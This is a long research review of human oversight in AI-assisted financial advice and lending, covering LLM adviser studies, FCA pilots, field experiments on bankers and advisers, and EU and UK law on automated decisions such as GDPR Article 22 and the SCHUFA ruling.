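Bakshi and colleagues tested a question of this kind on 200 of their households. When a household's latest risk answer differed from its previous one, the adviser asked about the change, and a scripted customer replied either that she had picked the wrong answer or that she had changed her mind. A mistaken answer moved the recommended amount in shares by an average of 33.5 points without the question and 1.9 points with it. The models still responded fully to customers who had changed their minds.

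Warning the models that risk answers were unreliable worked less well than the clarifying question, which gave the model new information. The warning halved the effect of mistakes, but also halved the response to real changes. In the main test, it raised the average recommended allocation to shares for people unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. The clarifying question was tested in a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the customer's reply was perfectly clear. Adding a customer's answers to three general questions about investment products brought no comparable improvement, so a firm has to choose a question that addresses the actual doubt.

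If a second model only rated the 58-year-old's recommendation, it would probably approve it, as the judge did in the study by Kempermann and colleagues when it had no profile to read. A firm could instead have the model list what must be true for the recommendation to suit her and mark anything she has not confirmed. The list should include "She won't need much of this money within five years", which the model can work out without knowing about the illness. If the same item appeared on every list, the firm could make it a required question.

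When one of these signals leads a regulated firm's chatbot to hold a recommendation, the firm could send an adviser the whole conversation and the reason for the hold, and the adviser could phone the customer. This works only if an adviser can call soon, because a customer who waits three weeks may well ask another chatbot.

### The FCA's two pilots

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, May 2025) describes two FCA pilots that tested how language models might help consumers with money. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of terms such as "annuity", each with an example. FCA staff scored the responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, freedom from jargon, and the quality of the example. More than 90% of the responses scored 4 or 5 on every measure. The best responses also lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9–10.

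The pilot still needed expert markers because the automated measure of accuracy only compared each definition's meaning with that of an existing one. If a model improved on the original, the software could give the new definition a lower score for being different, whereas an expert could recognise the improvement. Experts could also judge whether the technical details were right, which mattered because a few definitions were easy to read but inaccurate. Software was probably better at measuring readability, since experts already know the jargon.

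In the second pilot, people had to choose a savings account with help from a Q&A page, a chatbot, or both. Those with only the chatbot chose the right account less often. Few people used the chatbot much, but even those who did made worse choices than the groups with the page. Yet people who had seen a chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions.

The pilot only let users select from prepared questions, so it can't show whether a chatbot would have responded well to a customer who typed "I may need this money in the spring". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old. Current models can hold a proper conversation, which removes one of the pilot's main limitations.

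### When no firm stands in between

When a customer asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about her savings, no financial firm has set questions the chatbot must ask, nobody reviews the recommendation before she sees it, and no adviser will call her afterwards. Only she can check the answer, and she may have asked because she didn't know what to do.

Estimates of how many people use AI for help with their finances vary widely. In the April 2026 survey for Mills's review, 16% of British consumers who managed any of their own finances used AI to help. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys from 2025 in which around half of adults in Britain and the United States used language models for financial guidance. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap.

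Consumers have limited trust in these tools and a poor understanding of their risks. In Mills's survey, 26% of consumers considered them reliable for financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for financial services, 57% considered them reliable. Only 40% of all consumers knew they would have no formal route to compensation.

In July 2026, Mills called for a review of whether such models need regulating because they influence people's financial decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). A lawyer quoted in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* stressed that this was not a proposal for an immediate crackdown on big technology companies. In the same article, Greg Davies of the behavioural finance firm Oxford Risk said the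 advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot".

The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), published in August, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. His challenge has some force, since under the FCA's own guidance, advice with a disclaimer is still advice. In October, Rusu acknowledged that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). The FCA has still declined to push for new legislation. For now it is urging AI companies to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clear, as EconoTimes reported.

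The best argument for regulation is that it would make chatbot providers find out about customers' circumstances before recommending an investment, and give customers somewhere to complain. The best argument against it is that providers might refuse to discuss investments at all. That would be a loss, because Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move most people towards larger cash reserves and more diversified investments. Clearer warnings would preserve that benefit, but "This is not financial advice" gives the 58-year-old no reason to mention her partner. A chatbot that asked when she needed the money would serve her better.

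## Two field studies of what an adviser adds to machine advice

A human adviser who takes part in machine advice may change the advice itself or only how customers respond to it. Researchers have studied both possibilities with real customers at a German savings bank and an American investment service. In both places, the adviser's involvement changed what customers did, but there is little sign that it improved the investments they were offered.

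### Bankers with the final say

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They used past loans from a lending platform, so they knew which borrowers had repaid. The advice on each loan consisted of a recommendation on whether a typical customer should invest and a risk rating on a seven-step scale from extremely low to extremely high.

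The researchers produced the AI's advice with a neural network trained on about 1.06 million loans. The network estimated the chance of default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income, the interest rate and the purpose of the loan. It recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money. Its predictions were right 73% of the time on loans that were not in its training data.

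In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24, using the same seven facts. They gave a first recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave a final recommendation. The researchers withheld the AI's own recommendation so that the bankers couldn't copy it. They also chose two recommendations at random and paid bankers €10 for each correct one. The bankers spent about ten minutes on the whole task.

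The bankers agreed with the AI on whether to invest a little under 60% of the time before they saw its rating, and 70% of the time afterwards. Disagreeing with the AI in the remaining 30% of cases didn't make their advice more accurate. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

For the customers, the researchers chose ten of the loans and used the advice that bankers had given most often on each. The AI and the bankers disagreed about whether to invest in two of them:

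| Loan | AI | Bankers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 to a care worker for renovations, at 20% interest | Invest | Don't invest | Repaid, so the AI was right |
| €30,000 to an engineer for renovations, at 16% interest | Don't invest | Invest | Repaid, so the bankers were right |

The bankers corrected one of the AI's recommendations but changed another from right to wrong, so the bankers and the AI each got seven out of ten right. On a third loan, to a care worker with credit card debts, the AI rated the risk as low, while the bankers usually rated it as high. The bankers still usually recommended investing, and the borrower defaulted.

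Taking the most common answer also reduces the effect of differences between individual bankers, so a customer who dealt with one banker could get better or worse advice than the customers in this experiment did.

### How customers responded

That autumn, research assistants recruited customers visiting the two branches, and 130 of them gave usable answers. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of the ten loans, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least one customer in ten would win a draw and be paid the outcome of one of these decisions.

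The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first group of 45 received the AI's advice. The second group of 42 received the bankers' final advice and were told that it came from a banker who had worked with AI. The third group of 43 also received the bankers' final advice but were told only that it came from a banker.

The simplest comparison uses the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave exactly the same recommendation and risk rating:

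| Source named to the customer | Decisions that matched the advice before customers saw it | Decisions that matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| A banker working with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Overall, customers moved much closer to the recommendation when the advice came from a banker working with AI, but not when identical advice came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the share of decisions that followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points.

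The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated more than moderately risky. For safer loans it was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to want a human adviser's backing most when they might lose their money, which is also when a wrong recommendation can do the most damage.

Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI. They were therefore probably persuaded by the banker's involvement rather than by the idea that two advisers are better than one.

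One weakness is that the groups read different descriptions of their adviser. Both banker groups read that the banker's commission was designed to keep the advice in the customer's financial interest, while the AI group read no such promise. Some customers may have been responding to that promise as much as to the banker.

### What happened to their returns

Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by 45%. This sounds like 45% more euros, but it isn't. The researchers analysed the natural logarithm of the payoff plus one:

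ln(payoff + 1)

On this scale, losing the whole €100 lowers a customer's result by about 4.6, while doubling it raises the result by only about 0.7. The estimated effect was 0.371, which gives the 45% because e^0.371 ≈ 1.45. Avoiding a total loss on eight loans in every hundred could have produced the same effect, and would be worth about €8 a loan, averaged over all hundred.

Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from about €115 per loan before customers received advice to €111 afterwards. One reason is that both the AI and the bankers advised against a loan to a self-employed borrower that would have turned €100 into €231. Customers who were told about a banker working with AI still did better than the AI group on the researchers' scale, but following the advice more closely did not clearly lead to higher payoffs.

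### Why a banker was more persuasive

Customers might have followed the banker because they expected better advice, or because they felt more comfortable with a person involved. To find out, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 with German-speaking participants and analyzed the responses of 87 of them. Everyone saw the same ten loans and the same advice, and was told that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Only the description of the adviser differed, and it no longer mentioned commission.

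The banker still made a difference, though a smaller one. Participants followed 71% of the recommendations when a banker worked with the AI and 65% when the AI worked alone. After adjustments, the gap was about 7 percentage points.

Before learning the true figure, participants guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. They expected a banker using AI to be the most accurate, with an average guess of 76%, compared with 69% for an AI and 65% for a banker. But accounting for these expectations did not reduce the banker's effect, which suggests that they weren't the main reason for it.

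Participants' uncertainty mattered more. The banker's involvement increased how much participants followed the advice by 10.6 points among those who were less sure of their own first decisions, and by 2 points among the others. Unsure participants also reported more emotional trust in a banker with AI, meaning they felt more secure and comfortable relying on the adviser. Participants with more emotional trust followed more of the advice.

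This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people followed the banker, because the researchers could randomly assign the adviser but not participants' trust. Participants also rated their trust at the end, so someone who had just followed the advice might have reported more trust to be consistent.

### When the advice is wrong

If a person makes advice more persuasive without making it more accurate, customers will follow more good recommendations and more bad ones. Suppose a person's involvement raises the chance of following any recommendation by d. The average effect on a customer is then

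d × [qG − (1 − q)L]

where q is the share of recommendations that are right, G is the average gain from following a right one, and L is the average loss from following a wrong one. More persuasion helps customers on average only if q is greater than L / (G + L).

The bankers were right about seven of the ten German loans. Under the researchers' payoff formula, following their seven right recommendations instead of doing the opposite was worth about €412 in total, or €59 each. Following the three wrong ones cost about €304, or €101 each, which cancelled nearly three quarters of that benefit. With these gains and losses, persuading customers to follow recommendations hurts them on average when fewer than about 63% are right, not far below the 70% in the experiment. If the banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow each of the ten recommendations, they would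 gain only about €1.70 per loan.

Ten loans are too few to treat the 63% as a general rule. The experiment also can't show directly whether a banker made customers follow bad advice more often, because the advice was sound for all four loans in the simple comparison and Yang and colleagues did not report the effect separately for wrong recommendations. They warn, however, that people may rely too much on poor advice because a person is involved.

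A Canadian trial deliberately tested unsound advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), produced with Ontario's securities regulator, asked 7,771 adults to divide an imaginary $20,000 between shares, bonds and similar investments, and cash. Some received no suggestion, so that the researchers could see what people chose for themselves. The others answered three questions, about their age, how long they would invest and how much risk they would tolerate, and then received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai.

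A cautious investor might then receive a sound suggestion of 20% in shares or an unsound one of 75%. The researchers had to repeat the unsound part because their first version recommended 20% in cash, which was too much by the usual standards but about what participants already wanted.

People followed the suggestion most closely when it came from Alex with the AI tool. Their choices were 8.9% nearer to it than those of people advised by Alex alone, and about 6% nearer than those of people advised by Kai. Neither difference was statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were testing several comparisons. The trial therefore only weakly supports the German finding, despite having far more participants. Its participants also risked nothing, which may have made a person's reassurance matter less.

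Participants' choices were 74% closer to sound suggestions than to unsound ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people recognised bad advice, because they may have preferred something near the sound mix from the start. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, the regulator's own account of the trial, concludes that even unsound suggestions, whether from a person, an AI or both, materially changed people's choices.

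A reviewer might approve the portfolio of the 58-year-old with the sick partner after checking only that it matches her form. If the firm then tells her that "a qualified adviser has reviewed your recommendation", she has more reason to invest but no more protection against what the form left out. The firm would do better to say, "An adviser checked that this portfolio matches your answers, but has not asked whether you will need the money soon." This might put off some customers for whom the advice is right, but the firm could avoid that by asking them.

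### Matching clients with advisers

In the German experiment, the bankers never spoke to the customers they advised. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) covers advisers who talked to their clients for about two hours a year. It uses records from 2014 to 2018 of a large American service that combined automated portfolios with human advisers. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Greig works for Vanguard, though this doesn't invalidate the results.

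Software collected a client's age, income, investment horizon and preferences, then produced a financial plan and a portfolio. The client had to book a call with an adviser, who explained the plan and completed the sign-up. Afterwards, the software managed the portfolio, and the adviser answered questions and helped with matters such as tax and debt.

The service matched clients with advisers based on who was free for the first call and had room for more clients. This matching was quasi-random because it didn't depend on how good the adviser was, though it wasn't formally randomized. The researchers checked this by comparing nearly 50,000 clients, using data from before they joined. Clients of different advisers had similar wealth, investments and past returns. They differed slightly in age and sex, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

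The researchers measured how well each adviser kept clients by the share who stayed with the service. For each client, they calculated this share from the adviser's other clients, so that the client's own decision to stay or leave did not affect the measure. They then split the advisers into a higher-retention half and a lower-retention half.

Most clients stayed regardless of who advised them. After one year, 96.2% of clients matched with higher-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 95.5% of clients matched with other advisers. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%. At any given time, clients of the higher-retention advisers were about 25% less likely to leave.

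The advisers did not achieve this by choosing better investments. The software chose the portfolios and, as expected, clients of the same age had similar returns whoever advised them.

### After a loss

The difference between advisers grew when clients lost money. The table shows the share of clients who left in a month, depending on whether their portfolio had made or lost money in the month before:

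| Previous month's return | Lower-retention advisers | Higher-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Negative | 0.58% | 0.35% |

Out of every 10,000 clients of lower-retention advisers, about 58 would leave after a losing month, compared with 45 after a good one. For higher-retention advisers, about 35 would leave in either case. Clients in both groups also left more often when their average return since joining was negative. Higher-retention advisers still seemed to reduce this effect, but the evidence for that was weaker.

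No crash like that of 2008 occurred between 2014 and 2018. An adviser who can calm a client after a bad month might not be able to after a bad year.

Meeting records give some idea of what the higher-retention advisers did differently. They spent an average of 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others. Almost all the difference came from meetings the advisers arranged beyond the company's required check-ins. In falling markets, the lower-retention advisers spent more time with clients, perhaps because those clients had not understood beforehand that losses were normal. By then it was too late to persuade some of them to stay.

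Clients of lower-retention advisers also spent about 16% more time on the service's website than clients of higher-retention advisers, and logged in especially often when markets were falling. When they left, they were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach. Departing clients of higher-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance. They seem to have understood the service and decided that it wasn't worth the price, which is a good reason to leave.

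### Reassurance and learning

An adviser might keep clients by teaching them what to expect from the service, or by making it more pleasant to be a client. Greig and colleagues built a model to separate these two effects. In the model, a client starts with an estimate of how much better the service will do than her own investing, revises it every month, and leaves when staying no longer seems worthwhile.

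The revision follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest return − old estimate) / (n + 1)

Returns here are measured relative to what the client would earn on her own, and n is the number of months of past returns that would give her the same confidence. The researchers chose the values that best matched when clients actually left. For new clients of higher-retention advisers, n was about 235 months (nearly 20 years), and for the others it was about 140 months (12 years).

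Suppose the first month's return is 3 percentage points worse than expected. A client with the higher-retention adviser lowers her estimate of the monthly return by 0.013 points, and a client with the other adviser lowers hers by 0.021 points. Neither reacts much, but the second client is more likely to leave after several bad months.

The model also includes a benefit that clients get from staying in the service, regardless of their returns. This benefit could include relief from worry, trust in the adviser, and practical help such as tax planning. Advisers with higher client retention increased it by the equivalent of an extra 0.3% annual return, about what the service charged.

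The researchers then calculated how much a client would gain from moving from a lower-retention adviser to a higher-retention one:

| What changes | Value to the client, as a share of her initial wealth |
|---|---|
| Only her confidence about returns | 0.4% |
| Only the benefit she gets from staying | 8.9% |
| Both | 9.6% |

In the model, nearly all of the value comes from reassurance and other continuing benefits, and very little from learning. The full gain would be worth roughly $73,000 to the average client, who had about $758,000 in the service.

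That is a remarkable amount for 18 more minutes of conversation a year, and there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers inferred the service's value to clients from their decisions to stay, so their estimate would include a benefit even when an adviser persuaded a client to stay in a service that wasn't good for her. They also assumed that all new clients had the same, accurate expectation of returns. They acknowledge that part of the apparent $73,000 benefit could come from clients who expected higher returns than past performance justified.

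The learning explanation has another problem. If advisers mainly taught clients what they would eventually learn from experience, advisers should matter less to longer-standing clients. But the estimated extra protection against leaving after a losing month was 0.19 percentage points for longer-standing clients and 0.12 for newer ones. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a real difference, but they don't suggest that the effect fades.

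### When reassurance is the wrong response

Reassurance can help clients because people who sell after prices fall often miss the recovery. An adviser who helps a client hold on can be worth a good deal, even if the software chose every investment, provided the client is able to wait.

Suppose the 58-year-old phones an adviser when shares have fallen 10% and her £120,000 has dropped to £111,600. Shares go on to fall 30% in total. If the adviser tells her that markets go up and down and she stays invested, she has £34,800 left after paying the £60,000. If the adviser asks why she is worried, learns about her partner and moves £60,000 into cash straight away, she has about £43,600 left, roughly £8,800 more.

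The American study counts a client who stays invested as a success, so the first adviser could look like the better one. A client who withdraws a large sum for her family and leaves the service could count as a failure, even if leaving is right for her. A firm that rewards advisers for retention would encourage them to reassure clients without asking questions.

### What neither study measured

Neither team recorded whether a person found special circumstances that the software had missed. The bankers in the German study could not have found any, because they saw facts about the borrower but not the customer, and gave advice for a typical customer. They could have advised the 58-year-old to invest in a sound three-year loan with no way of learning that she needed the money in 18 months. The accuracy figures measure how well bankers and AI predicted repayment, not whether the advice suited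 the customer.

The American advisers had a much better chance of hearing about an illness or an upcoming expense. Greig and colleagues had records of how long meetings lasted, who arranged them and what they were for, but did not report what advisers learned in them. None of the three most common reasons for leaving was a change in the client's life, although one of them, moving money to another company, could have had almost any cause, including such a change.

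Clients' similar returns don't settle the question either. Advisers might rarely have discovered anything that should change a portfolio, they might all have been equally good at discovering such facts, or the cases might have been too rare to affect the averages. The study also had no clients without an adviser, so it compared advisers with one another and not with software alone.

A service that matches clients this way could measure discovery without much extra work by having advisers record, after each first call, any new fact that changed the recommendation. Suppose one adviser finds a large upcoming expense for 20 of 500 clients and another finds one for only 5 of 500. Because the matching gives them similar clients, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the second adviser would probably be missing about 15 people like the 58-year-old. The firm could then listen to the first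 adviser's calls to learn which questions reveal these expenses, and add those questions to the form.

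## Loan decisions in Europe: what counts as review, and whether reviewers catch errors

Lending in Europe has the clearest law on what counts as human review, and researchers have tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes in credit decisions. But a loan decision is about whether a lender should risk its own money, while a recommendation is about what a customer should do with hers. A rejected applicant also knows that the decision went against her, whereas the 58-year-old with the sick partner had no reason to question a portfolio that matched her answers. Tests of credit decisions can therefore show how well people check a machine's reasoning, but we can learn less from them about whether people discover facts that nobody entered.

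### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use health data.

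This wording seems to leave a gap when one company's software calculates a credit score and an employee of another company refuses the loan, because each company can argue that it made no automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman identified as OQ applied for a loan in Germany. SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay, gave the lender negative information about her, and the lender turned her down. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

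The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

For Article 22 to apply, there had to be a decision, software had to make it alone, and it had to affect the person significantly. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. The effect was also clear, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It was less obvious that a score was a decision, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The CJEU reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

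The court also found that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without the explanation she was entitled to. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU therefore ruled that when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets a loan, producing the score is an automated decision. EU law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

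In *Crediting Humans*, a study of German lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) take the ruling to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. Their reading goes a little further than the case, which was about the agency that made the score rather than how carefully the bank's staff had checked it. But the logic is the same, because the CJEU looked at how much the score influenced the refusal, not at who signed it.

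The ruling gives no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much, and a high rate of agreement between staff and the score is hard to interpret. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may be accepting the score without thinking, or they may be examining each file properly and finding that the score is usually right. To tell which, the bank could look at what other evidence staff considered and what they do when a score is wrong.

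Article 22 applies less clearly to investment recommendations than to loan decisions. A customer can ignore a suggested portfolio, so the suggestion may not count as a decision about her. A service that trades for her without asking each time comes closer to making one.

### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

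Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

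The Act is more permissive than EU law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. A firm can generally let software decide alone if it informs the customer and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

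The ICO set out its interpretation in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it updated on 31 March 2026 and put out for consultation. The law firm Keystone Law, writing for employers, summarises the British test as requiring that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Someone who carefully reviews a sample of loan refusals a month later would fail this test, as would an employee who has to follow the score.

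In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This may be partly because firms benefit from interpreting the term generously. If a firm's review counts as meaningful, the special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. A customer whose file an employee only glanced at could then have fewer rights than one refused by software alone. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

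### Two newer EU laws

The EU's AI Act covers the software's design as well as its use. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Software that recommends investments is not on the high-risk list, so this duty would not cover the 58-year-old's portfolio.

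An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive is in effect, and Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* dates its implementation to 20 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, if a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She does not have to show that software decided alone, so a lender can't avoid these duties by adding a nominal reviewer.

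An applicant's right to give her point of view is especially useful when the lender is missing a fact. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive does not require the information for a creditworthiness assessment to include sensitive categories of data, which under the GDPR include health data. A lender may therefore not know about an illness until the applicant mentions it.

However, the right mostly helps people who have been refused. Suppose a couple bring home €4,000 a month, spend €3,000 on essentials and apply for a loan with monthly repayments of €500. The software approves the loan because they would still have €500 to spare. But it has no record that one of them is ill and that their income will soon drop to €3,200, which will leave them €300 short every month. The couple got the answer they wanted, so they are unlikely to request a review.

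The lender has its own reason to ask about such things before it lends. Under the directive's text, as reproduced by Lawplayer, the lender can't later cancel the agreement or change it to the customer's disadvantage on the grounds that it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### The Commission's experiment

A reviewer with full authority to reject a machine's advice may still use that authority badly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and give some separate results for the bankers in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*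 (2025).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points. Applicants could then send back any amount of this, and they returned 108 points on average. In the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

The researchers used these results to train two versions of an AI for each task. The generic version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality.

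Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, and the others saw grades from either the fair or the generic version of the AI. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned more if a borrower they had chosen repaid more.

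The professionals mostly seem to have paid little attention to either version of the AI. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, despite the warning.

The bankers would have done better to follow the advice:

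| Bankers' AI | Average repaid by the borrowers they chose | Average repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109 points | – |
| Generic | 110 points | 120 points |
| Fair | 107 points | 115 points |

Without AI, the bankers did about as well as random choice, and using one did not help them. The table probably overstates the AI's performance somewhat, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same pool of applicants, without setting aside a separate group for testing.

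Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans. The bankers showed no bias on either count, so the overall pattern came from the hiring side. The researchers' main analysis of how the AI changed these biases combines the two professions:

| AI | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | German professionals favoured Germans, while Italian professionals showed no such bias |
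| Fair | The bias disappeared | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| Generic | Choices shifted towards men | Professionals chose Italian applicants less often, and the change was larger among Italian professionals |

The conference paper reports that the generic AI turns the bias against men into a bias against women, while the longer report finds this reversal among male professionals in particular.

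Advice that people follow only slightly more often than chance can still change outcomes. Suppose lenders choose one borrower from each of 10,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and without advice would choose men and women equally often. If an AI recommends the man every time and lenders follow it 55% of the time, men get 5,500 loans and women get 4,500.

### Too much trust and too little

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem in the experiment was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. People followed strong advice only 55% of the time. There was also a hint of automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine, since the generic AI influenced people even after a warning.

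They also found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred Italians, for instance, were more likely to choose Italians, whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A fair AI therefore does not ensure a fair decision if the person in charge can override it for their own reasons.

The researchers had also worried that a fair AI might make discrimination easier, because a prejudiced reviewer could start from a neutral score and adjust it precisely. They found no sign of this, as reviewers' preferences had about the same influence with an AI as without one.

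Prejudice may not explain every override. Predicting how much money a stranger will send back is an unusual task, even for a banker. People whose choices are no better than random may be biased, but they may also be distracted or guessing. The effect of stated preferences shows that bias explains some of the overrides, but it doesn't show how many.

The Commission's summaries could give readers different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the later article might think overseers generally followed a biased AI's advice.

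Telling reviewers to challenge the software more often would help if they approve everything, but would do harm if they already reject good advice, so a firm needs to know which problem its reviewers have. Asking them how much they rely on the software isn't enough to find out. In the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant link between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

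The better approach is to compare reviewers' overrides with later repayment, but lenders can do this only for loans they approved, because they never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Participants also saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not ask questions, so the experiment tested only how well they judged the facts they were given. In interviews afterwards, they said they were better than AI at judging cases individually, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. One banker said staff could depart from an AI's risk estimate if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer, which the experiment did not allow.

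### Can applicants spot the errors?

The right to contest a decision is most useful to applicants who can recognise a bad one. For the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether 8,860 British adults could do this. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five cases, accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision in each, and earned money for every correct judgement.

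The algorithm was right in two cases and wrongly refused credit in the other three. In one of these, it counted a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, it used only the applicant's debt collection record and left out an income of £180,000 and modest use of existing credit. In the third, it left out important facts, including an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the data the algorithm had used, how important each item was and how it affected the chance of approval. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

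The table shows how many people correctly challenged each error:

| Error | All available data | Data used and their importance | Combination | Combination with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Explaining the algorithm's reasoning helped people slightly with the false fact but made them much worse at noticing bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that a false fact may be easier to spot when there is less to read. For the other errors, they suspect that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its own logic but forgot to ask whether that logic made sense. The experiment was not designed to test these ideas, but the especially poor results with the exact rule fit the second idea.

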